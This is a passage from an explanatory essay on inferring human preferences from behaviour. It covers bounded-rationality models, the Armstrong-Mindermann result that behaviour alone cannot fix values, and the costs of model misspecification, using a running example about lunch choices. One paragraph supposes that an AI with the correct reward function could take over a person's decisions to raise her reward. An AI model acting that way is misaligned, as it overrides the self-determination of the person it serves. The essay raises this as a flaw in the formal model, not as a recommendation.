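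*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites several biases that researchers have explained by resource rationality. People may overestimate extreme events because, when they can imagine only a few possibilities, it makes sense to include the ones that matter most. Habits can let people act without planning when time is short. The paper recommends building such limits into value learners as prior assumptions. Such an AI would give more weight to choices people make after long deliberation and would not take every hasty choice as evidence of what they want.

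The principle is only as informative as its assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. If designers can assume whatever amount fits the data, they can explain almost any habit as the best use of someone's time. They need independent evidence of that effort, such as how long a person takes to decide.

### Inferring goals and limits together

An AI doesn't have to decide in advance which limits a person has. It can treat them as unknown, like her preferences, and infer both from what she does. Evans and colleagues describe a possible agent by a list $\theta$ that contains its beliefs, its utility function $U$, the strength of its discounting $k$ and its noise level. The list also includes its type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. After observing a sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$, their program applies Bayes' rule:

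$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

To calculate $P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)$, the program simulates how each possible agent would plan and computes how likely that agent would be to take the observed actions.

Evans and colleagues tested this on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. In one case, the agent takes the shortest path to the café but turns into the farther doughnut store at the last moment. If it had wanted a doughnut all along and knew the map, it would have gone to the nearer store. The program infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnut, since it set out for the café, but not too much more, since it gave in.

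In another case, the agent reaches the café by a long route that avoids the doughnut stores and passes a closed noodle shop. It may be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and pairs each possible belief with the preferences that would explain the route. If the agent thought the shop was open, it must have valued noodles highly, but if it knew the shop was closed, it could have valued them any amount.

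The case closest to Ana's combines three trips, two ending at a doughnut store and one at the café. Using a model without discounting, the program infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and this rises if the prior gives less probability to noisy choices.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the agent liked the café rated explanations of its behaviour, and gave the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, people without that evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most plausible explanations matched theirs.

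The evidence on the three trips is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The 54% is also a different kind of measure from the model's 59%, because it is the share of people who held an opinion, while the model's figure is a degree of confidence. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program reasons as people do, and both could be wrong. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

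### Planners that stop early

The map was small enough for a program to work out complete plans for every possible agent. In larger problems, neither the observer nor the person observed can do that. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues therefore model a person who plans a little, acts, and plans again (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, 2020). They point out that even 18-month-olds will help an adult whose plan has failed, which requires the children to recognize what the adult was trying to do.

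Each time their simulated agent needs a plan, it draws a random search budget $\eta$, the number of states it will examine before it stops. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution,

$$\eta \sim \text{NegBinomial}(r, q),$$

where $q$ is the chance of continuing after each state and the agent gives up after $r$ failures to continue. With $r = 2$ and $q = 0.95$, the settings in their main tests, the agent examines 38 states on average. The search itself is also noisy. It usually explores whichever state $s$ looks cheapest, with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$, where $f(s,g)$ is the estimated total cost of reaching goal $g$ through $s$ and $\gamma$ is the amount of noise. The agent then follows its partial plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

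To infer a goal, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. After every action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. This avoids solving the whole planning problem for every possible goal.

One test problem has an agent looking for one of three gems behind locked doors, using keys that each work only once. An agent that plans too little may waste its key on the wrong door and never reach the gem. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such attempts and judged which gem the agent wanted. The bounded-planning model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisy rationality. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people changed their minds about its goal, but the noisy-rationality method's inferences didn't change because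 it treats undoing an earlier step as an ordinary slip.

The accuracy results are more mixed than these correlations. Halfway through an attempt at the gems, the bounded planner identified the right goal in 74% of cases and the noisy-rationality method in 33%, which is no better than guessing. But the noisy-rationality method failed mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations in the time allowed. When the researchers gave it the agents' paths in advance, it reached 60% halfway through and 80% at the three-quarter mark, when the bounded planner was still at 74%. The researchers had also generated the imperfect attempts with their own model of a planner, which gave their method an advantage.

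They addressed this by also testing the method on data from other sources. When five people attempted the problems, it identified their goal in 79% of cases for the gems and 73% for a problem about spelling words with blocks. In the block problem, accuracy fell to 43% for simulated agents that judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than the observer assumed. All the tests gave the observer a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, but nobody could list everything Ana might want.

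### Estimating how far people think

Jacob and colleagues also model people who stop planning early, but they estimate how much planning each person or group does. They call this quantity a latent inference budget. If an agent with reward function $R$ would take action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s; R, b)$ after $b$ steps of computation, the observer averages over the possible budgets:

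$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \eta_i)\; \pi(a \mid s; R, b).$$

Here $\eta_i$ describes how the budgets of person or group $i$ are distributed. The observer looks for the reward function and the budgets that together make the observed actions most likely. Planning separately for every budget would take too long, but many planning methods can stop at any point and return their best answer so far, so one long run provides the answers for all the shorter ones.

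The researchers first tested the method on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked. The researchers had generated the data with the same model, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not that people plan this way.

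Two tests on human data produced much smaller differences. In one, a speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is even more purple. With players grouped by skill, the budget model inferred the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a noisy-rationality model 83.9%. With games grouped by difficulty instead, the budget model scored 82.7% and the noisy-rationality model 83.5%. The budget model did, however, infer that the weakest players always spoke literally and that stronger ones sometimes reasoned about their partner.

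The other test was to predict moves in human chess games. The budget model predicted 44.17% of moves correctly, compared with 43.77% for the best previous approach, which varies how widely a player explores instead of how long. The model's estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect if they measured how much the player was thinking.

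For a value learner, those budget estimates are more useful than the small gains in accuracy. If the AI knows that Ana seldom thinks past the meal, it can give less weight to what her choices seem to show about the evening. But chess makes the problem easier because every player wants to win, so the researchers assumed a shared goal and attributed differences between players to their budgets. Ana and her neighbour may buy different lunches because they think for different lengths of time or because they like different food, and pooling their choices would confuse these two explanations.

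### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the method to other limits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* had called for models in which people save effort, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies this idea to attention. A person who can't consider everything in front of her must decide what to include in her plan, and the method infers from her actions what she tends to overlook. The paper tests the method on driving scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, but with simulated driver behaviour. The test therefore shows that the method can scale to realistic scenes, but it doesn't show whether real drivers have these biases.

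*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes the restriction to a short list of goals. It represents a goal as a small computer program, which can include subgoals, their order and physical constraints. It infers the program by assuming that a bounded planner produced the demonstration. A robot could use this method to learn that someone wants the plates stacked before the cups. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs jointly, as Evans and colleagues did, but still uses the Boltzmann formula to model the choice of action.

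People also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. If Ana has just moved to the city, her first month of lunches is better evidence of which places she has found than of her tastes. In one version of their model the learner has "no regret", meaning her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, her behaviour converges to noisy rationality with the right values. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences in these settings, and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

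Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice methods to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects these methods to inverse reinforcement learning and describes an approach that recovers both a person's rewards and how much reward she implicitly gives up to gather information. That would let researchers test for bounded rationality in choice data instead of assuming it. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) holds the goal of a task fixed and infers only how individuals differ in their actions and effort. A value learner could use such tasks to measure Ana's limits when it already knows her goal, but it would still have to assume that she has the same limits when she chooses lunch.

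Another way to separate goals from limits is to choose better situations to observe. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments in which a person's behaviour will reveal the most about how she plans. In Ana's case, if the AI starts out undecided between noise and hyperbolic discounting, another purchase at the bakery window gives it no information, because both models predict 73%. An advance order gives it only about 0.07 bits on average, but the information accumulates over repeated orders.

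### Whether people have utility functions

Every model described so far gives Ana a utility function and attributes the rest of her behaviour to limits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the assumption that people's behaviour is well modelled as maximising a utility function, even approximately. Its first argument is that human errors are systematic. People judge the same option differently depending on how it is described, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complex for anyone to solve optimally. Resource rationality could account for much of this while keeping utility functions, so the argument counts mainly against noisy rationality.

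The paper's further objection to reward functions is that they score each step by the current state and action alone. Suppose Ana promises on Monday to bring a friend a cake on Friday. The promise makes delivering the cake more important, but a reward function can't reflect this on Friday unless the state includes a record of promises. A utility function over whole histories can reflect it, but is much harder to infer.

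Even a utility function over histories assumes that a person can compare any two outcomes. The paper gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without considering them equal. Slightly improving one option can distinguish this from indifference. If Ana were indifferent, an extra month's wages in one country should make her prefer it, but if she finds the options hard to compare, she may still prefer neither. A noisy-rationality model would treat an even split in her choices as equal utility, and so would wrongly predict that the extra wages make her prefer that country.

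The paper proposes to model such decisions in three stages. Ana first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as health, pleasure and thrift. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can in that context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. On this view, she constructs her preferences from her reasons, so an AI that learned only the final ranking would not know how she would construct a ranking in a new situation.

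A toy model shows how several values can make a utility function impossible. The pseudonymous writer orthonormal (2017), in *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, describes an agent with three rankings of outcomes that chooses whatever at least two of them favour. Suppose that Ana ranks meals in these ways:

- by health, salad, then soup, then doughnut;
- by price, soup, then doughnut, then salad;
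- by pleasure, doughnut, then salad, then soup.

A person who chooses meals by majority vote among three internal rankings might take salad over soup, soup over a doughnut, and a doughnut over salad. No utility function can fit these choices, since the salad would have to score higher than itself. But the AI can still learn something from the rankings, because if all three put one meal above another, it should not serve the person the lower-ranked one. orthonormal thinks a real brain is even harder to model than this example.

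Kosoy gives further reasons for assuming that people have utility functions, beyond her point that asking what is good for them presupposes that they have values. She argues that people who learn about their own irrational behaviour recognise it as irrational and change it, which suggests that it was a mistake and not part of what they wanted. She also suspects that many of the experiments on irrationality would not replicate. She treats the theorems that derive utility functions from consistent choice as evidence, not proof, and thinks the better argument is how much successful theory rests on utility functions. She would abandon the assumption if someone showed that an alternative was better or found a concrete problem that utility functions could not solve.

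Her argument works well for the doughnuts. If Ana reads about hyperbolic discounting and starts ordering ahead, she has treated her earlier purchases as mistakes. It works less well for the two countries, because someone who learns that her preferences are incomplete may find nothing to correct. The critics also accept that people have values but deny that those values fit on a single scale, and the first claim doesn't imply the second. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* takes a middle position, describing people as fairly goal-directed but only "partially" consistent in the way the theorems require.

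Designers can allow for this without giving up the mathematics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions the option of giving each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. If the salad's range is 9 to 11 and the doughnut's is 5 to 7, the AI can conclude that Ana prefers the salad. If both countries have ranges of 20 to 60, the AI has no basis for choosing between them and should leave the decision to her.

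## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's preferences

An AI can tell hyperbolic discounting from noise by having Ana order her lunch in advance, because the two models predict different orders. Other explanations of her behaviour predict the same choices in every situation but attribute completely different preferences to her, so no experiment on her choices can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such explanations always exist, and argued that some of the wrong ones are simpler than the right one.

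### Any reward function fits

Their argument starts from an AI that already knows Ana's entire policy $\pi$, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split the policy into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. For example, the claim that Ana cares only about standing in the rain fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores this wish and always produces what she actually does. Her behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

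Asking Ana does not avoid the problem, because her policy includes how she would answer any question. When she says that she wants to eat well, she may be reporting a value, or she may care only about doughnuts and have a habit of saying sensible things. She would say the same words in either case, so the AI needs an assumption about when people's statements reflect what they want.

Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, besides the harmless one of scale. A single environment may reveal too little about an optimal agent's goals, but an observer can fix that by watching the agent in more environments. More environments do not help here, since each compatible planner already accounts for what Ana would do in all of them. In terms of probability, the AI needs to know how well a reward function explains her policy:

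$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The system cannot calculate this without $P(p)$, its prior beliefs about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without another premise.

An AI that knows nothing about the planner also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have earned and the reward it does earn. If $\rho$ is the AI's own policy, then

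$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\rho',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho', R).$$

Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose it must send Ana either vegetables or doughnuts, and the meal she wants scores 1 while the other scores −1. Sending the wrong meal gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. If the AI always sends vegetables, its regret is 2 if she wants doughnuts. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever meal she wants. No plan can guarantee less, because a plan's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the gap in reward between the best and worst plans, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

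Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents with a corrupted reward signal. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in this part and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

### Five explanations of a doughnut

The proofs use deterministic policies, so suppose Ana always buys a doughnut when she stands at the bakery window and always chooses the salad when she orders ahead. Most people would say she prefers the salad and gives in to temptation when a doughnut is within reach. Her policy also fits three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and a fifth that reverses this explanation.

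| Planner | Reward function | What Ana would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted: gives too much weight to whatever is near | Salad 1, doughnut 0.6 | Prefers salad and sometimes gives in |
| Indifferent: produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always does exactly what she wants |
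| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always does exactly what she least wants |
| Tempted, but reverses the sign of every score before planning | Salad −1, doughnut −0.6 | Dislikes both meals, salad more, and pursues what she dislikes |

All five explanations predict the same purchases, but an AI would act very differently depending on which one it accepted. With the first, it would help Ana order ahead. With the second, it would have no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy explanation, it would find no mistakes to correct, and with the anti-greedy one, it would obstruct whatever she does. With the last, it would try to keep salad away from her.

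The last pair comes from a construction that works for any planner. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so if a pair fits Ana's behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed fits it too.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. The degenerate pairs look like contrivances that this preference should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not, if simplicity means description length $K$. The argument has four steps:

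1. Take any pair that fits Ana's behaviour, including the simplest one.
2. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy.
3. Another short program can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it gives a score of 1 to each action that matches the policy and adds a search for the highest score.
4. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant $c$ longer than any other pair that fits.

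In symbols, for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing both signs also changes the length by at most $c$, and probably by much less, since it only adds two minus signs.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the ordinary explanation of Ana, which would make that explanation the simplest. But the designer would need to know the answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which can express the operations in the argument briefly. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

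The size of the constant also matters because, as a referee of the draft pointed out, a large constant lets a great many pairs count as being among the simplest. An AI that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit could also treat a difference of 100 bits as overwhelming evidence. The theorem therefore leaves open whether simplicity strongly favours the ordinary explanation over the degenerate ones. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. If the two minus signs add 5 bits, simplicity favours either the ordinary explanation or the reversed one by at most $2^5 = 32$ to 1, and the theorem does not determine which.

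Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising computing time, as some measures of agency do, does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would allow a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's would allow the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows a mixture in which Ana is modelled as indifferent at the bakery window and greedy when she orders ahead.

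### Whether the ordinary explanation is complex

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much longer than that minimum, so an AI that selects for simplicity would choose a wrong explanation over an acceptable one. They do not try to prove this, because formally defining an acceptable explanation would probably solve the whole problem.

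Their first argument is that an acceptable explanation contains a lot of detail about human error. In one well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each kind of product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy explanation of Ana needs no such detail, because under it she never errs.

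The second argument is that this detail goes beyond what Ana's policy contains. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Some regard the violation as a mistake, and others defend it. Some change their minds when they hear the opposing argument. An explanation of her behaviour would therefore reflect the culture and history of whoever constructed it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating goals from errors and have not found one.

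There is a plausible case against the conjecture. If Ana's brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest description of her policy may consist of those two parts. That description would then account for the details of her errors with little extra length, and the ordinary explanation would be about as short as possible. How far brains divide up in this way is a question for neuroscience. Even if they do, the reversed pair would be almost as short, so the AI would still need another reason to reject it.

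### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error, which observation alone cannot supply. One example is noisy rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more. Another is the assumption that Ana's discounting is an error. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough and that the AI could learn the rest from data.

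People seem to infer each other's preferences without effort. Someone who hears Ana resolve to eat salad and then sees her leave the bakery with a doughnut will usually conclude that she gave in to temptation. Most other observers would agree, and Ana might too. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. People probably share these assumptions because they have similar brains and judge others with much the same mental processes they use to judge themselves.

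Designers could have the AI treat as errors whatever people generally judge to be errors. People's agreement does not prove that their shared assumptions are true, but this may matter less for a value learner than it would in physics, since the aim is to help Ana by standards she would accept. The larger difficulty is that the agreement is limited. People from different cultures disagree, most people are partly blind to their own biases, and even the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values. An AI that deferred to Ana's judgment of her own mistakes would have to decide which of her judgments to use.

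A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal version of the argument, suggested the weaker assumption that people learn from experience, so the choices they drift towards are the ones they prefer. In the commenter's example, a small child chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time, the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. This assumption would work for many everyday choices without requiring anyone to be rational at the start. But a person who tries cigarettes may also smoke more reliably by the fiftieth time, and the assumption would treat her addiction as evidence of what she prefers.

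### Looking inside the brain

Two people who behave identically may reach their decisions in different ways. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper illustrates this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls.

A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other. If she wants the money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob to win, she may have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call alone doesn't reveal her motive, but an observer could identify it by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's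 manner.

In the example, the two calculations are short computer programs whose variable names show what they represent, but a brain has no such labels. The observer would have to know which activity in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents a wish to win, and this is hard to establish without already interpreting her behaviour. Watching Alice play other games, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, would help an ordinary observer, who already makes many assumptions about what people want.

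Even complete knowledge of a mechanism may leave its goal open. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button repeatedly. If someone outside operates a switch, it changes to pressing a second button, and operating the switch again changes it back. That is everything there is to know about how it works. Three accounts of its goal fit equally well:

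- It wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would.
- It wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint.
- It wants whatever it is doing at the time, and the switch changes its wants.

Some readers thought that this machine was too simple to have goals. One compared it to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses the button. The reply was that many human values that people have not examined closely behave the same way, because influences of doubtful relevance push them back and forth. If an advertisement leads Ana to switch from salad to doughnuts, the AI must choose among the same three explanations: the advertisement manipulated her, released her from a diet she never wanted, or changed her tastes.

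Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. The AI can apply this definition only after it has determined what she wants. The definition also has the uncomfortable consequence that an AI with the correct reward function can increase Ana's reward by taking over her decisions if she acts less than perfectly on her own preferences. The formal model contains nothing about self-determination, so the AI has no reason to leave those decisions to Ana unless self-determination is part of her reward function.

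Brain data would still be useful, because the AI would have to explain them as well as the person's choices. Sotala's proposal to give more weight to liking than to wanting relies on such data, but favouring liking is also a normative assumption.

### Predicting people instead

Even a perfect model of a person's behaviour would leave open the problem of working out what she values, although researchers sometimes hope that better models will eventually reveal human values. Christiano illustrates this with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The designers have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and they must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this version wide open, and thinks it would remain very hard for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

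A perfectly accurate model of Ana would buy exactly as many doughnuts as she does. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is better, but here the AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard if it is to do better than she does. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He expects describing human error to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also warns that a principled answer to what the brain optimises will most likely be reproductive success, which is not what the designers want.

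He is not pessimistic about narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is accurate enough. Designing a city or running a company affects too many things for such a simple model to work. A commenter suggested that where a preference is unclear, the AI could try to preserve the person's ability to act for herself. This seems a sensible default, though it means the designers have chosen autonomy as a value in advance.

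Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, which makes it attractive to rely on them directly. His 2012 proposal does this by giving the AI whatever goal a modelled person would choose after long reflection. The designers could test the AI's predictions over shorter periods against what Ana does.

The designers still have to make a normative assumption, because they must choose when to consult Ana. At the bakery window she would ask for a doughnut, but after a week of thought she might ask for help avoiding them. If the designers choose the later request, they assume that time and calm bring people closer to what they want. Most people would find this assumption easier to examine and discuss than a mathematical account of her planner. But nobody could check the AI's prediction of what she would think after a thousand years of reflection.

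### Learning the errors from data

The AI could also learn the planner from examples, which would avoid the need to write down a list of human errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. The researchers also made a noisy version of each type.

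A neural network served as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing a policy. When the researchers knew the rewards, they could adjust the network until it reproduced the observed behaviour. Once it was trained, they could keep it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Because the impossibility result rules out learning both the planner and the rewards from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Every method assumed that a person plans the same way on similar maps. One method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. Another received no rewards but started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers compared these with methods that assumed a fixed planner. They scored each method by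 the share of the available reward that an AI would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

| What the method assumed about the planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| It is unknown, but the rewards are known for most examples | 89.5% |
| It is unknown, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| It is unknown, with no starting point | 2.6% |

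Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with a normative assumption. Without a near-optimal starting point, the method recovered almost nothing about the rewards. However, on new maps with the same rewards, this version correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. An engineer who judged the two versions by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one with useless rewards, which is the failure Christiano describes.

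The learned planners introduced errors of their own, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was optimal, a method that assumed this and calculated the plans exactly collected 98% of the reward, while the two learning methods collected 87% and 89%. The exact method also beat them for every type of simulated person with a systematic bias but no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of these agents eventually reached the best square, and knowing its location was nearly enough for a good score. With noisily rational agents, however, the exact method collected only 9%. They conclude that value learners will need a middle ground between learning human errors from data and building in what psychologists already know.

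The experiment used no real people, and its strongest assumptions would be hard to meet outside a simulation. Designers can give someone a goal in a paid task and learn how she pursues it, but she may plan her lunch differently. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Inferring values from other values

Evidence other than a person's behaviour can also reveal their values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* observes that people can often predict the values of someone they have never met. Someone who knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin can still be confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten health and other things that nearly everyone values. An ordinary utility function can't support this inference, because it records how much a person values each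 outcome but not whether she values one for the sake of another.

The proposal separates the intrinsic value $r(o)$ of an outcome $o$ from its total value:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The impact term measures how much the person expects $o$ to change her chances of each other outcome $x_i$ that she cares about. Suppose staying healthy is worth 10 to Ana and falling ill is worth 0. If she believes that eating salad regularly raises her chance of staying healthy from 60% to 70%, its impact is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. If her enjoyment of the taste adds 0.2, its total value is 1.2. An AI that knew how much she values health could then estimate the value of any food from her beliefs about its effects.

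The AI could not use the formula to check whether it had started from the right values. If every value in the formula changes sign, both sides change sign and the equation still holds. An AI that began with the reversed explanation of Ana would infer that she wants a scorpion in her bedroom, and that inference would be consistent with the formula. The method relies on another normative assumption, that people pursue means that suit their ends. The paper reports no experiments, and it leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she values smoking only because she wrongly believes it is harmless.

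### The assumption in Kosoy's measure

Kosoy's agency measure gives a goal a higher score the shorter it is to state and the harder it is to achieve as well as the agent does. The measure appears to escape the reversed explanation by making a normative assumption of its own. This is an interpretation of the formula, not Kosoy's own account of it.

In the earlier example, an agent made the best possible ten yes-or-no choices for a goal that takes 4 bits to state, and scored $10 - 4 = 6$. Reversing the goal makes the same policy the worst possible one. Every policy then does at least as well, so the agent's performance contributes 0 to the score. If the minus sign adds 1 bit to the goal's description, the total is $0 - 5 = -5$, so the original goal scores much higher than its reverse.

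The measure favours the original goal over the reversed one because it compares the agent with policies that achieve *at least* as much of the goal. If it used policies that achieve *at most* as much, the original goal would score −4 and the reversed goal 5. No observation of the agent could show which formula to use. Kosoy's choice amounts to assuming that agents try to get what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute, and simplicity works much better as a criterion when combined with this assumption. The measure also gives low scores to the other degenerate explanations, because every policy achieves a goal of zero equally well and a goal that rewards whatever the agent does is penalised for its length.

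The same assumption causes trouble when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ana makes six of her ten choices by ordering ahead and takes the salad each time. She makes the other four at the bakery window and takes the doughnut. If her goal is to eat salad, 386 of the 1,024 possible policies would do at least as well, so her performance contributes only about 1.4 bits. Stating the goal takes 4 bits, so the score is −2.6. A more elaborate goal, to have salad when she orders ahead and a doughnut when she is at the window, fits her choices perfectly, which contributes 10 bits. Even if this goal takes 7 bits to state, it scores 3.

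In this example, the measure would treat Ana's weakness for nearby doughnuts as part of what she wants. An AI that relied on it would keep supplying doughnuts at the window. The AI would need a further assumption to classify those purchases as errors, for example that choices people make in advance reveal more about their values than choices they make in front of the food.

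## What a wrong model of human limits costs

Even if the designers have identified Ana correctly and made the assumptions they need to separate her goals from her errors, their model of her limits will still be wrong in places, because nobody has a complete account of how people choose. Researchers use the term misspecification for this mismatch between the assumed model and how people actually choose.

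An essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describes several ways this can happen in inverse reinforcement learning. The model may be wrong about what a person can do. If the AI doesn't know that the café is closed on Mondays, it will count every Monday doughnut as a choice against the salad. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. The model may also treat an involuntary action as a choice. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in video will record a punch, and a learner may infer that the pilot wanted to hurt somebody.

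The model may also be wrong about what a person knows or remembers. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed will seem to enjoy the walk if the AI assumes she knew it was closed. Someone who often resets her passwords because she forgets them will seem to like resetting them if the AI assumes she remembers them.

### Why more data can make the error worse

More observations do not correct a mistake in the model, and they can make the AI more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the AI is certain that Ana's only limit is noise. It must decide whether she values the doughnut 1 unit more than the salad or the salad 1 unit more than the doughnut. She would buy the doughnut 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. Each doughnut therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by $e$, about 2.7, and each salad divides them by the same amount. If the AI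 starts with even odds, they become

$$e^{\,\text{doughnuts} - \text{salads}}.$$

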